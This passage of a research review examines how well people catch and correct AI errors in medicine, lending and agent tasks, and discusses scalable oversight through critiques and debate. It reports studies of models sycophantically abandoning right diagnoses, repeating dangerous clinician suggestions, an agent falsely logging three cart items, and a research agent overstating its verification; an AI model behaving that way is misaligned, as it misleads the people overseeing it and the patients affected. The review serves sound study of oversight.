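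The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors normally compare possible diagnoses in a similar way. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, but in three of them the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

The reasoning also takes longer to read, averaging 189 words compared with 63 for the single diagnosis. Doctors' opinions are a poor guide to whether such text is worth the time, because the radiologists rated all three forms about equally helpful. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI.

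Simpler changes to the screen may help as much. Telling second readers in Strasbourg that an AI had made the first reading appears to have led them to make more corrections, and a clearer list of lymph nodes may have helped residents find wrong prescriptions.

### Using the AI's confidence

A confidence score can direct attention to the findings most likely to be wrong. It would have worked well in Guangzhou, where all 15 of the AI's errors were among its less confident results. But several of the French pathologists accepted wrong diagnoses despite a low-confidence label, so displaying the score is evidently not enough.

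A hospital could instead use confidence to decide who sees what. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave the AI too little weight. They benefited most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and did worse when the AI was unsure.

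Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases in which it is confident and having clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are uncertain. Clinicians would then not see many of the AI's weakest suggestions. But nobody would catch the AI's errors in the confident cases, because nobody would check them.

### Replacing a score with a yes or a no

An expert who sees a score from 0 to 100 must decide how much weight to give it. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether loan specialists would decide better if they saw only whether the score was above or below a cutoff.

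The researchers recruited 149 specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real loan applications from the lender Home Credit, ten in each of five conditions. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time, and paid the specialists 10 cents for each correct decision. The AI's score was its estimate of the chance of repayment.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
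|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The cutoff of 50 worked better than every other condition, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact score. Removing information helped here, but Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that someone who weighed all the evidence correctly should see the exact score.

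The theory concerns people who weigh evidence incorrectly. For example, when a specialist and an AI judge the same loan application, their opinions rest on some of the same facts. If the specialist treats her own impression as separate evidence, she counts those facts twice. Suppose the application looks weak to her, but the AI estimates a 60% chance of repayment. If the AI has already used everything she knows, she should approve the loan. Instead, she lowers the estimate below 50% because of her own impression and refuses.

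Suppose the screen tells a specialist only that an applicant's score is above 50. Scores above 50 are typically well above 60, so this message is more persuasive than an exact score of 60 would be, and she approves. But applicants with very high scores can lose out, because a specialist with strong doubts might approve on seeing a 95 but refuse on seeing "above 50". Which effect is larger depends on how many applicants fall into each group, so only an experiment can settle it.

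The theory also says roughly where to put the cutoff: at the score where someone who knew nothing else would switch from refusing to approving. If *p* is the chance of repayment, *b* the benefit of a good loan and *l* the loss on a bad one, lending is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*. The cutoff is therefore

*p* = *l* / (*b* + *l*)

The experiment rewarded correct approvals and correct refusals equally, so the cutoff for approving a loan was a 50% chance of repayment. If a bad loan lost four times as much as a good one earned, the cutoff would be 80%.

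Moving the cutoff changes both what the message recommends and who follows it. Raising it from 50 to 70 makes a "yes" more persuasive, but applicants who score between 50 and 70 then get a "no" even though most of them would repay. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the simple cutoff is close to the best one if a small shift in the cutoff would change few people's willingness to follow the message and those who follow it have fairly typical impressions of the applicants.

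This is strong evidence that presentation affects decisions, but it isn't evidence that the specialists caught more of the AI's errors. They improved by following the AI more, which alone would have been right 82% of the time, and they had no useful information that it lacked. Loan officers like those in Zhejiang, who learned new facts by interviewing borrowers, might lose something if the lender hid the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a fact-checking experiment with online participants in which simplifying the AI's signal didn't help.

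No single format suited everyone. When offered a choice, 69 of the specialists chose the exact score, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI. Using a model, the researchers estimate that choosing a cutoff for each specialist based on past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's gives experts an answer of their own to defend, which should reduce anchoring. But it also takes time, and experts have to start without the AI's help, which is usually good.

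In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American physicians diagnose up to six written cases in an hour with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to work as a partner. One group saw the system's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answer into the system and could then revise it. In both groups, the system could compare the two analyses and criticise each diagnosis.

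Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output before answering and 82% when they answered first and then saw it. The second group's initial answers, written without AI, scored 75%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. But physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient. They also took about a minute less per case, although that difference was not statistically significant.

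The result does not show which order is better for catching errors. The AI scored nearly 90% by itself and the researchers planted no mistakes, so early exposure to its advice was much more likely to help physicians than to mislead them. The opposite order could work better in a trial with more wrong advice.

Having physicians answer before the AI does also leaves a record of what the AI changed. Without that record, nobody can tell which physicians would have done better alone. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the AI's response.

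The trial also found that an AI's second opinion was influenced by seeing the physician's answer first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answer, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard that answer, but in only 3% when it had gone first. An AI that copies a doctor's mistake falsely confirms it. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing the analysis after the doctor has answered.

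Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over unaided physicians to their design, because an earlier trial that used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot found no significant benefit. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may explain part of the difference.

In their loan experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong also varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's signal first. The signal came first in about 10% of cases. In most cases, specialists gave an estimate before seeing the second piece of information. Neither the order nor the early estimate systematically affected their decisions.

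Judging before seeing the AI's marks is nevertheless practical in large programmes. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how radiologists in the Swedish MASAI screening trial read each mammogram first without the marks and then with them. AI-supported screening found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard double reading, and nearly halved the reading work without increasing false alarms. However, the trial had no group that saw the marks from the start, so the order of reading may have contributed nothing to these results.

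### Flagging an error or fixing it

Correcting a finding usually takes more work than accepting it, so reviewers have a reason to let errors pass. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers who were not specialists. Each checked ten tables from company reports to see whether an AI had extracted the right greenhouse gas emissions figure. The researchers wrote the supposed AI answers themselves.

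All participants had to flag wrong figures, and half also had to type the correct ones. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to type the right figure accepted more wrong figures, as expected, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). By a rough calculation from the rise in accuracy and the fall in errors caught, their rate of rejecting right figures was about five percentage points lower. The accuracy difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

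The extra step made people disagree with the figures less often, so they accepted more wrong figures but also changed fewer right ones. The paper's abstract mentions the first effect but not the second, which makes the step look simply harmful. If only 10% of the figures had been wrong instead of four in seven, the same changes in these rates would have reduced the total number of errors, because there would have been many more right figures to change by mistake. Whether it is better for people to disagree less depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false correction.

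Flagging an error doesn't supply the right answer. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people find errors and correct them, so that reviewers don't create extra work for themselves by finding one. This requires a second group of reviewers.

Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on whether they had to fix it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying a rule about what counts as a valid figure. In another table, only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct figure, because recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. An interface can't easily make up for a reviewer not knowing such rules and methods.

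Beck and colleagues also varied the AI's early accuracy. Some participants saw three wrong figures at the start and others saw three correct ones, but the two groups performed alike on the remaining tables. Three early mistakes evidently did not make people more careful, at least in a task this short.

People's attitudes had a clearer effect. Among participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, the more sceptical ones rejected more figures, both wrong and right, and were more accurate overall. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so rejecting more of them tended to raise a person's score. The same people could easily do worse than their colleagues if the AI were usually right, so the result doesn't mean that organisations should recruit sceptics as reviewers.

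### Responsibility, bonuses and training

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of 75 pence if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. Rewards or greater responsibility should help if experts miss errors because they aren't trying hard enough, but more effort can't help people who don't know the relevant rule. The bonus may also have been too small or too hard to win.

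In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) recruited 96 physicians through a Chinese online platform and divided them into four groups of 24. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis, they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if it differed from the advice.

| What the physicians learned about responsibility | Right final diagnoses |
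|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders appear when the physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Giving physicians full responsibility did not improve their accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that liability alone makes doctors check more carefully. The reminders worked much better, but physicians who saw them also agreed with the AI more and changed their own answers more often than those in the first group. They may have improved by accepting good advice, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the group with shared responsibility also changed its answers more and did worse. That group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, however.

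Liu and Wu do not report separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong, so it is unclear whether the procedure changed the share of AI errors that physicians caught. The procedure also included no second review when the physician and the AI agreed, so it would probably have missed many of the errors in Guangzhou, where the pathologists and the AI were often wrong on the same cases. Reminders may also lose their effect after months of daily use.

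The evidence on training is mixed. Physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course on AI. In the NASA flight experiment, a short lesson on automation errors helped students reject wrong instructions but did not help them notice missing ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite research suggesting that training to reduce bias works only when it is extensive, and that any benefit is limited to the subject taught. Conti and colleagues recommend training radiologists to recognise cognitive biases but did not test this.

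Training may work better when it covers specific mistakes. A half-hour lesson on the typical flaws of AI-generated images made intelligence analysts more accurate, though mostly by reducing false alarms.

### Planting errors in routine work

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by slipping known errors into their ordinary work. A log of overrides can't show this. Beck and colleagues suggest placing deliberately altered items throughout a task and adapting the task according to whether reviewers notice them.

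The test also needs findings known to be correct, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Three of the physicists who checked radiotherapy margins flagged every wrong margin, but between them they also flagged 31 of 48 correct ones.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate also requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. At one planted error per 100 real findings, that reviewer would have to check about 2,000 findings to produce this rough estimate. A department could get a more precise figure sooner by combining results from all its reviewers, but the average might hide a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

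Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and a hospital must remove every one before it can affect a patient. Reviewers who know about the test may also reject more findings, both right and wrong. For example, they might catch 75% of planted errors instead of 60%, but also overturn 6% of known correct findings instead of 2%. This would mean that the test had made them more suspicious, and total errors would fall only if more than about 21% of the AI's findings were wrong.

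## Does catching an error repair the decisions that follow?

Catching an error often does not repair the decisions that follow. In the most detailed test so far, an AI fixed about three-quarters of its errors when told what it had got wrong and why, but only four cases in ten then stayed safe through the next two decisions. A human reviewer may also notice a wrong finding and leave it in place, or correct it but still choose the treatment that the original finding implied.

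### Noticing an error without changing anything

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured whether people noticed an AI's errors separately from whether they changed their own ratings. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points off the original. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

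The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They noticed larger errors more often, disagreeing with 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. But they revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so noticing an error made little difference to whether they revised a rating.

Raters in this experiment were often right to change nothing. They had already rated each video independently, and someone who had correctly given a video a 4 had no reason to change it after seeing the AI's incorrect 2. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings on planted errors moved towards the AI's wrong score and away from the reference answer, by a rough calculation from the published rates. The 44% also counts disagreement rather than correct final answers, so it is not a catch rate.

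Noticing an error without correcting it does more harm when the AI's output is kept unless someone changes it, as with a draft note or a tumour outline. For example, one radiation therapist at MD Anderson described all three planted errors aloud and then approved every scan.

People deciding whether to accept advice also let errors through, even when they trust the wrong advice less on average. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 invented cases. The AI recommendation was wrong in 11 of them. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of 748 (50%). They also rejected 16% of the right ones.

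Choudhury and colleagues point out that lower trust in wrong advice does not mean people will reject it. But their data on average trust do not show that anyone doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway. Participants accepted far more of the right recommendations than the wrong ones, so average trust would have been lower for the wrong ones even if everyone had trusted every recommendation they accepted and no others. Participants also came from a paid online panel that gave the researchers no proof of their qualifications.

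Intensive-care doctors did much better at stopping dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw doses presented as an AI's recommendations, and chose again. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give them automatically. For 92% of the unsafe doses, they either said they would stop the dose or asked for a senior colleague's help. The unsafe doses were extreme, which probably made them easier to recognise.

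A recommendation may still influence a clinician who rejects it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician's own dose moved towards the AI's, using a weight from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the AI's dose), and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Equal weights would be worrying, because the same weight moves the dose further when the advice is more extreme. If a doctor starts at 100 ml of fluid an hour and gives the AI a weight of 0.1, advice of 200 ml moves the dose to 110 ml, but advice of 1,000 ml moves it to 190 ml. However, the 76 unsafe trials may have been too few to detect a real difference in the weights.

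### The right category and the wrong plan

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents in Turkey on both the finding and the decision that follows it. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. For each report, they assigned a BI-RADS category and then recommended a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up or routine yearly screening. Each resident saw only one estimate per case, either right or wrong.

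When the AI's estimate was wrong but the residents had named the right category, they still chose the management the estimate implied in 19.4% of cases. The opposite combination, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in 4.3%. Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees judge independently when classifying a lesion but not when deciding how to manage it.

That comparison is inconsistent with the paper's totals. When given wrong estimates, the residents chose the right category in 93 of 150 readings and the right management plan in 101, so the plan alone was right in eight more readings than the category alone. If 19.4% of the 93 right categories (18 readings) came with a wrong plan, then 26 readings had a right plan despite a wrong category, which is 17% of all readings, not 4.3%.

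The 19.4% also doesn't directly measure how often residents changed their plans. Nobody recorded what the same resident would have recommended without the AI or with a correct estimate, and some residents would have paired a correct category with a wrong plan anyway.

The paper's simpler comparison is more convincing. A wrong estimate lowered the share of correct management plans from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct categories also fell, from 72.7% to 62.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. Almost all of the decline in management plans occurred among the ten less advanced residents, whose share of correct plans dropped from 77.3% to 45.3% overall and from 92% to 48% in cases of cancer. The share hardly changed among the ten who had completed their breast-imaging training. A hospital that checked only the categories would have underestimated the effect on patients.

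Fear of blame can also stop people from acting on their own judgment of a finding. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment felt legally obliged to follow up marks they doubted.

Recognising an error can also lead to an unnecessary change. *SIRIS* (2026) tests AI models on pairs of engineering problems with the same simulation flaw, which changes the best choice in only one of them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol identified the flaw in nearly every response but abandoned some recommendations that it did not affect. Human reviewers also need to judge whether an error affects the decision, because the right treatment may be the same even if a lesion was measured a millimetre too large.

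### Replaying a hospital stay from the first error

In radiotherapy, a program calculates the dose from the contour, so correcting the contour before planning also corrects that part of the plan. Decisions during a hospital stay follow less automatically, because each day brings new test results and someone has to decide again what to test, what to treat and when to send the patient home. An AI can still give dangerous advice the day after it incorporates a correction.

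Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested this by replaying 300 cases in stages. The cases came from heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital (96), an American database of hospital records (96), and teaching cases from several specialties (108). At each stage, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions. It proposed diagnoses, tests and treatments, and indicated whether the patient should stay in hospital. The researchers ran seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on the others.

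Raters with clinical backgrounds scored every decision in a sample of 300 runs, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if following it could credibly cause moderate or severe harm. Among runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% in the Chinese cases, 76.2% in the American cases and 39.6% in the teaching cases included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common fault was failing to recommend something urgent, which a doctor who reviewed only the final diagnosis would not have seen.

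To test correction, the researchers stopped each run at its first error that called for action. They restarted it several times from that point, each time with different feedback, and followed the next two stages. One version received no feedback. Another was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. A third received a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reasons. The raters judged 150 of these errors without knowing which feedback the AI had received.

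| Feedback to the AI | Original error gone at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection without reasons | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with clinical content | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Simply rejecting a finding fixed hardly any more errors than saying nothing. Many review systems give experts little more than a button to accept or reject, and these results suggest that a rejection achieves very little if the same AI then carries on. The same content in ordinary prose fixed 72.6% of errors, so the form of the explanation made no real difference.

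The content of the correction clearly helped, but fixing the error did not always make the case safe. Of every 100 errors that received a correction, about 40 led to what Chen and colleagues call a safe recovery, meaning that the error was gone, the next decision was at least defensible, and no new unsafe problem appeared within two stages. In another 21, the AI fixed the error but made a new potentially unsafe decision. In about 13, it fixed the error but its next decision was not defensible. The remaining 26 errors persisted.

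Corrections still did more good than bare rejections. Per 100 errors, they fixed about 49 more and led to about 10 more new problems, although the data are consistent with anything from 2 to 19. Many of the new problems would have occurred without any feedback, since 16% of the uncorrected runs developed one.

The extra problems may arise partly because corrections go out of date. If a doctor tells the AI to treat a suspected heart attack, and the next day's blood tests make a heart attack unlikely, an AI that still follows the correction will be wrong. Claims that the latest evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection. By a rough calculation, such claims account for only about a third of the difference in new problems between corrections and rejections. Another possible reason is that, once its first error is corrected, the AI proposes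 new tests and treatments, each of which can be wrong.

### Who wrote the corrections

An AI model drafted these corrections from the faulty decision, the evidence available when it was made, and another AI's description of the error. The raters considered 72% of the corrections clinically valid and found that 9% introduced a new risk. Practicing doctors might write better or worse corrections, depending on their expertise, how well they know the patient, and how tired or rushed they are.

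Some of the errors were also doubtful, because an AI judge had selected all 150 and the clinical raters confirmed only 84. In the other 66 cases, the correction may have changed a decision that was already acceptable, as a reviewer does in a false overturn. The main result holds without those cases. Among the 84 confirmed errors, the fix rate was 54 percentage points higher with corrections than with bare rejections, and the rate of new problems was 11 points higher.

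Even the clinical ratings are a rough standard. In a separate pilot, ten raters judged the same 50 suspected errors, and their agreement on whether each could cause moderate or severe harm was barely above chance. The experiment also left out the person who would normally see the AI's next recommendation. A doctor who had corrected one AI error could also catch a later one if she was still checking the AI's work.

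Research on other AI agents suggests further reasons why a good correction may not last. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a programming agent that received advice identifying all five parts of a repair. It followed some of the advice, later undid a correct change, and submitted an incomplete fix. In one set of travel-planning failures, *PIVOT* (2026) found that the mistake usually became visible late, long after failure had become unavoidable. Of 20 such cases, failure became unavoidable partway through in 14, at the first step in four and at the last step in two. Fixing one booking could also push the trip over budget, although every step looked sound on its own.

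### When the clinician steers the AI

Besides correcting an AI, doctors tell it what they suspect and what they plan to do. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this information affects the AI's advice, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight language models.

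Each model analysed the case alone, then again with either an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps or a flawed list that left out the right diagnosis and included poor next steps. Its instructions were to do its own analysis and not copy the clinician. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's list and 5.4 points less often with the flawed list. The flawed list's effect ranged from almost nothing to a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

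The two averages do not show that good input helps more than bad input harms. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve by copying it, whereas the flawed list only omitted it.

Models also repeated poor next steps from the flawed lists that clinicians had judged could cause a patient's death. On average, a model repeated 32% of these steps in at least one of 20 attempts, and 5% in more than half of the attempts. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which a clinician's wrong assumption shapes the model's answer, which then appears to support the assumption. Neither study measured whether this happens with doctors.

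Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had been right.

| Model | Accepted a right correction | Gave up a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3, without extended reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
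| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

The models that accepted most of the valid corrections also tended to accept wrong ones. GPT-4o agreed with almost anything, so a doctor could not infer from its agreement who was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely gave up a right diagnosis, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of valid corrections. An expert's ability to repair an AI's work therefore depends on the AI as well as the expert, and the 73.6% in the hospital replays could be much higher or lower with another system. These models are about a year old or older, and newer ones may behave differently.

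Telling the AI that the clinician was unsure or inexperienced reduced the harm from bad input. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, the flawed list had lowered the share of answers containing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. A sentence admitting the clinician's doubt, or an instruction describing the clinician as inexperienced, removed that loss and kept the benefit of the expert's list. These warnings did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. The researchers tested them on the models' first analyses, not during the arguments, so it is unclear whether an AI warned that its user may be wrong would also reject a valid correction.

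## What follows for human oversight of AI that works in many steps?

When an AI works through many steps, small error rates add up, and a reviewer has to catch nearly all of the errors to keep most long jobs free of them. AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out by searching the web, running code or changing records, can take dozens of steps before they deliver a result. The people overseeing them may lack the time to check everything, or may know less about the subject than the AI does. Scalable oversight is a set of methods meant to let people supervise such work anyway, for example by having a second AI criticise the first one's output. In experiments so far, these methods have helped modestly and only under some conditions.

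### How errors add up over a chain

By the formula for a single finding, review leaves a share *r* = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f* of the findings wrong. If a job has *n* steps, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the job ends without an uncorrected error is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

Suppose an AI makes an error in 5% of its steps, and a reviewer corrects half of these errors and never makes a correct step wrong. About 78% of ten-step jobs would then finish without errors, compared with 60% without review. For fifty-step jobs, the share would be 28% with review and 8% without. For 95% of ten-step jobs to finish without errors, the reviewer would have to correct about 90% of the AI's errors. Even then, about 22% of fifty-step jobs would contain at least one error.

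The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Review of a ten-step job, with errors in 5% of steps | Jobs that end clean |
|---|---|
| No review | 60% |
| Reviewer catches half of the errors | 78% |
| Same, but also spoils 2% of right steps | 64% |
| Same, but spoils 5% of right steps | 47% |
| Catch rate falls steadily from 50% at the first step to 5% at the last | 69% |
| Two reviewers, each catching half, who miss different errors | 88% |

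False overturns do so much damage because most steps are already right. In this example, review does more harm than good once the reviewer wrongly overturns more than about 2.6% of the right steps. The second readers in Strasbourg (5.2%) and the pathologists in Guangzhou (6.7%) both exceeded that rate, though on quite different tasks.

Reviewers' accuracy on their own is a poor guide to how many AI errors they will catch, because they tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The Guangzhou pathologists were right in 83% of readings without AI but caught only 22% of the AI's errors. If reviewers caught 83% of errors, 92% of ten-step jobs would end without an error. If they caught 22%, only 67% would, even if they never overturned a correct finding. Adding a second reviewer doesn't help if that person misses the same errors as the first.

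The falling catch rate in the table represents fatigue, and the size of the drop is invented. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, says that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule, which is a reason to expect some decline.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If the AI improves until only 1% of steps are wrong, 90% of ten-step jobs will have no errors even without review. A reviewer who still catches half of the errors raises that to 95%, but one who has become less watchful and catches only a fifth raises it to 92%. If the less watchful reviewer also makes one in 200 correct steps wrong, the share falls to 88%, which is worse than with no review.

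Two other assumptions make the calculation too pessimistic. Errors may cluster in hard jobs instead of spreading evenly. If half of all jobs have no errors and the other half have them in 10% of steps, 67% of jobs end with no uncorrected errors when there is no review, and 80% do with review. An uncorrected error also doesn't always ruin the result. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes errors from which the agent later recovers from those it never corrects.

 

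### Checking steps as well as results

An AI agent's final answer can look right even when one of its steps was wrong. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares two AI auditors of a customer-support agent. One sees only the customer's request and the agent's reply, while the other also sees every action in between. If the agent pays a refund without confirming that the customer is eligible, the reply can look fine, and only the second auditor can find the fault. In an example from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a research agent gave the correct title of an essay but overstated how far it had verified the evidence. Someone who relied on that claim for another purpose could be misled.

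However, checking only the final result can work as well as checking every step. In the ten-step example, a single review at the end that fixed half of the faulty jobs would leave 80% of jobs free of errors, slightly more than ten separate reviews would. Step-by-step checking is worth the effort if errors are easier to spot where they arise, or if a step has irreversible consequences.

AI agents' errors can arise in fairly predictable places. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents complete paperwork for invented radiology patients, such as recording whether a doctor had received an urgent finding. All 502 serious errors arose when the agent wrote the document or reported the task complete, and none when it was looking up information, so a hospital could concentrate human review on what an agent is about to write. The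 errors also clustered in certain cases. Without added safeguards, all six agents made a serious error in three of the 48 cases, and none did in 21.

People find it hard to check an agent's steps even when they can see all of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its actions. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave it tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log entry that it had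 put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

The second study tested three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a text that linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted wrong results often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart of the process would encourage that judgement. In the last study, a new display based on requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People who missed errors were also more confident with the new display.

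Some users in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) overlooked an agent's first mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later. Even trained reviewers who check each step often disagree about what counts as an error. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators inspected each step of long agent runs, and their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any catch rate measured against such labels is therefore approximate.

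### Critiques and debate

A person who can't judge an AI's answer directly may still be able to judge an argument about it. In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. A simpler method is to have an AI write a critique of the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but also that AI critics invent problems. Critiques could therefore raise both the catch rate and the false-overturn rate.

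Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on questions they could barely answer alone. Each of the 192 participants got four two-choice questions on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with an older OpenAI chatbot, and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually right. Its direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

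Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after discussing the questions with the chatbot, but the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. Participants reached the right answer in 72 (37.5%) of the 192 cases the chatbot had got wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had less to correct. By a rough calculation, participants also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the chatbot had answered correctly.

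Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when its direct answer was wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy (73% versus 69%) could be due to chance. In another experiment, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

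*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results from debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, each defending one of two statements in three short turns. People chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, which was false half the time, the share barely changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

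The 16-point rise is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of only 92 people, too few to show that the 57.6% accuracy after the debate is clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

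Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because AI developers would like to automate much of this supervision.

### Choosing what people should check

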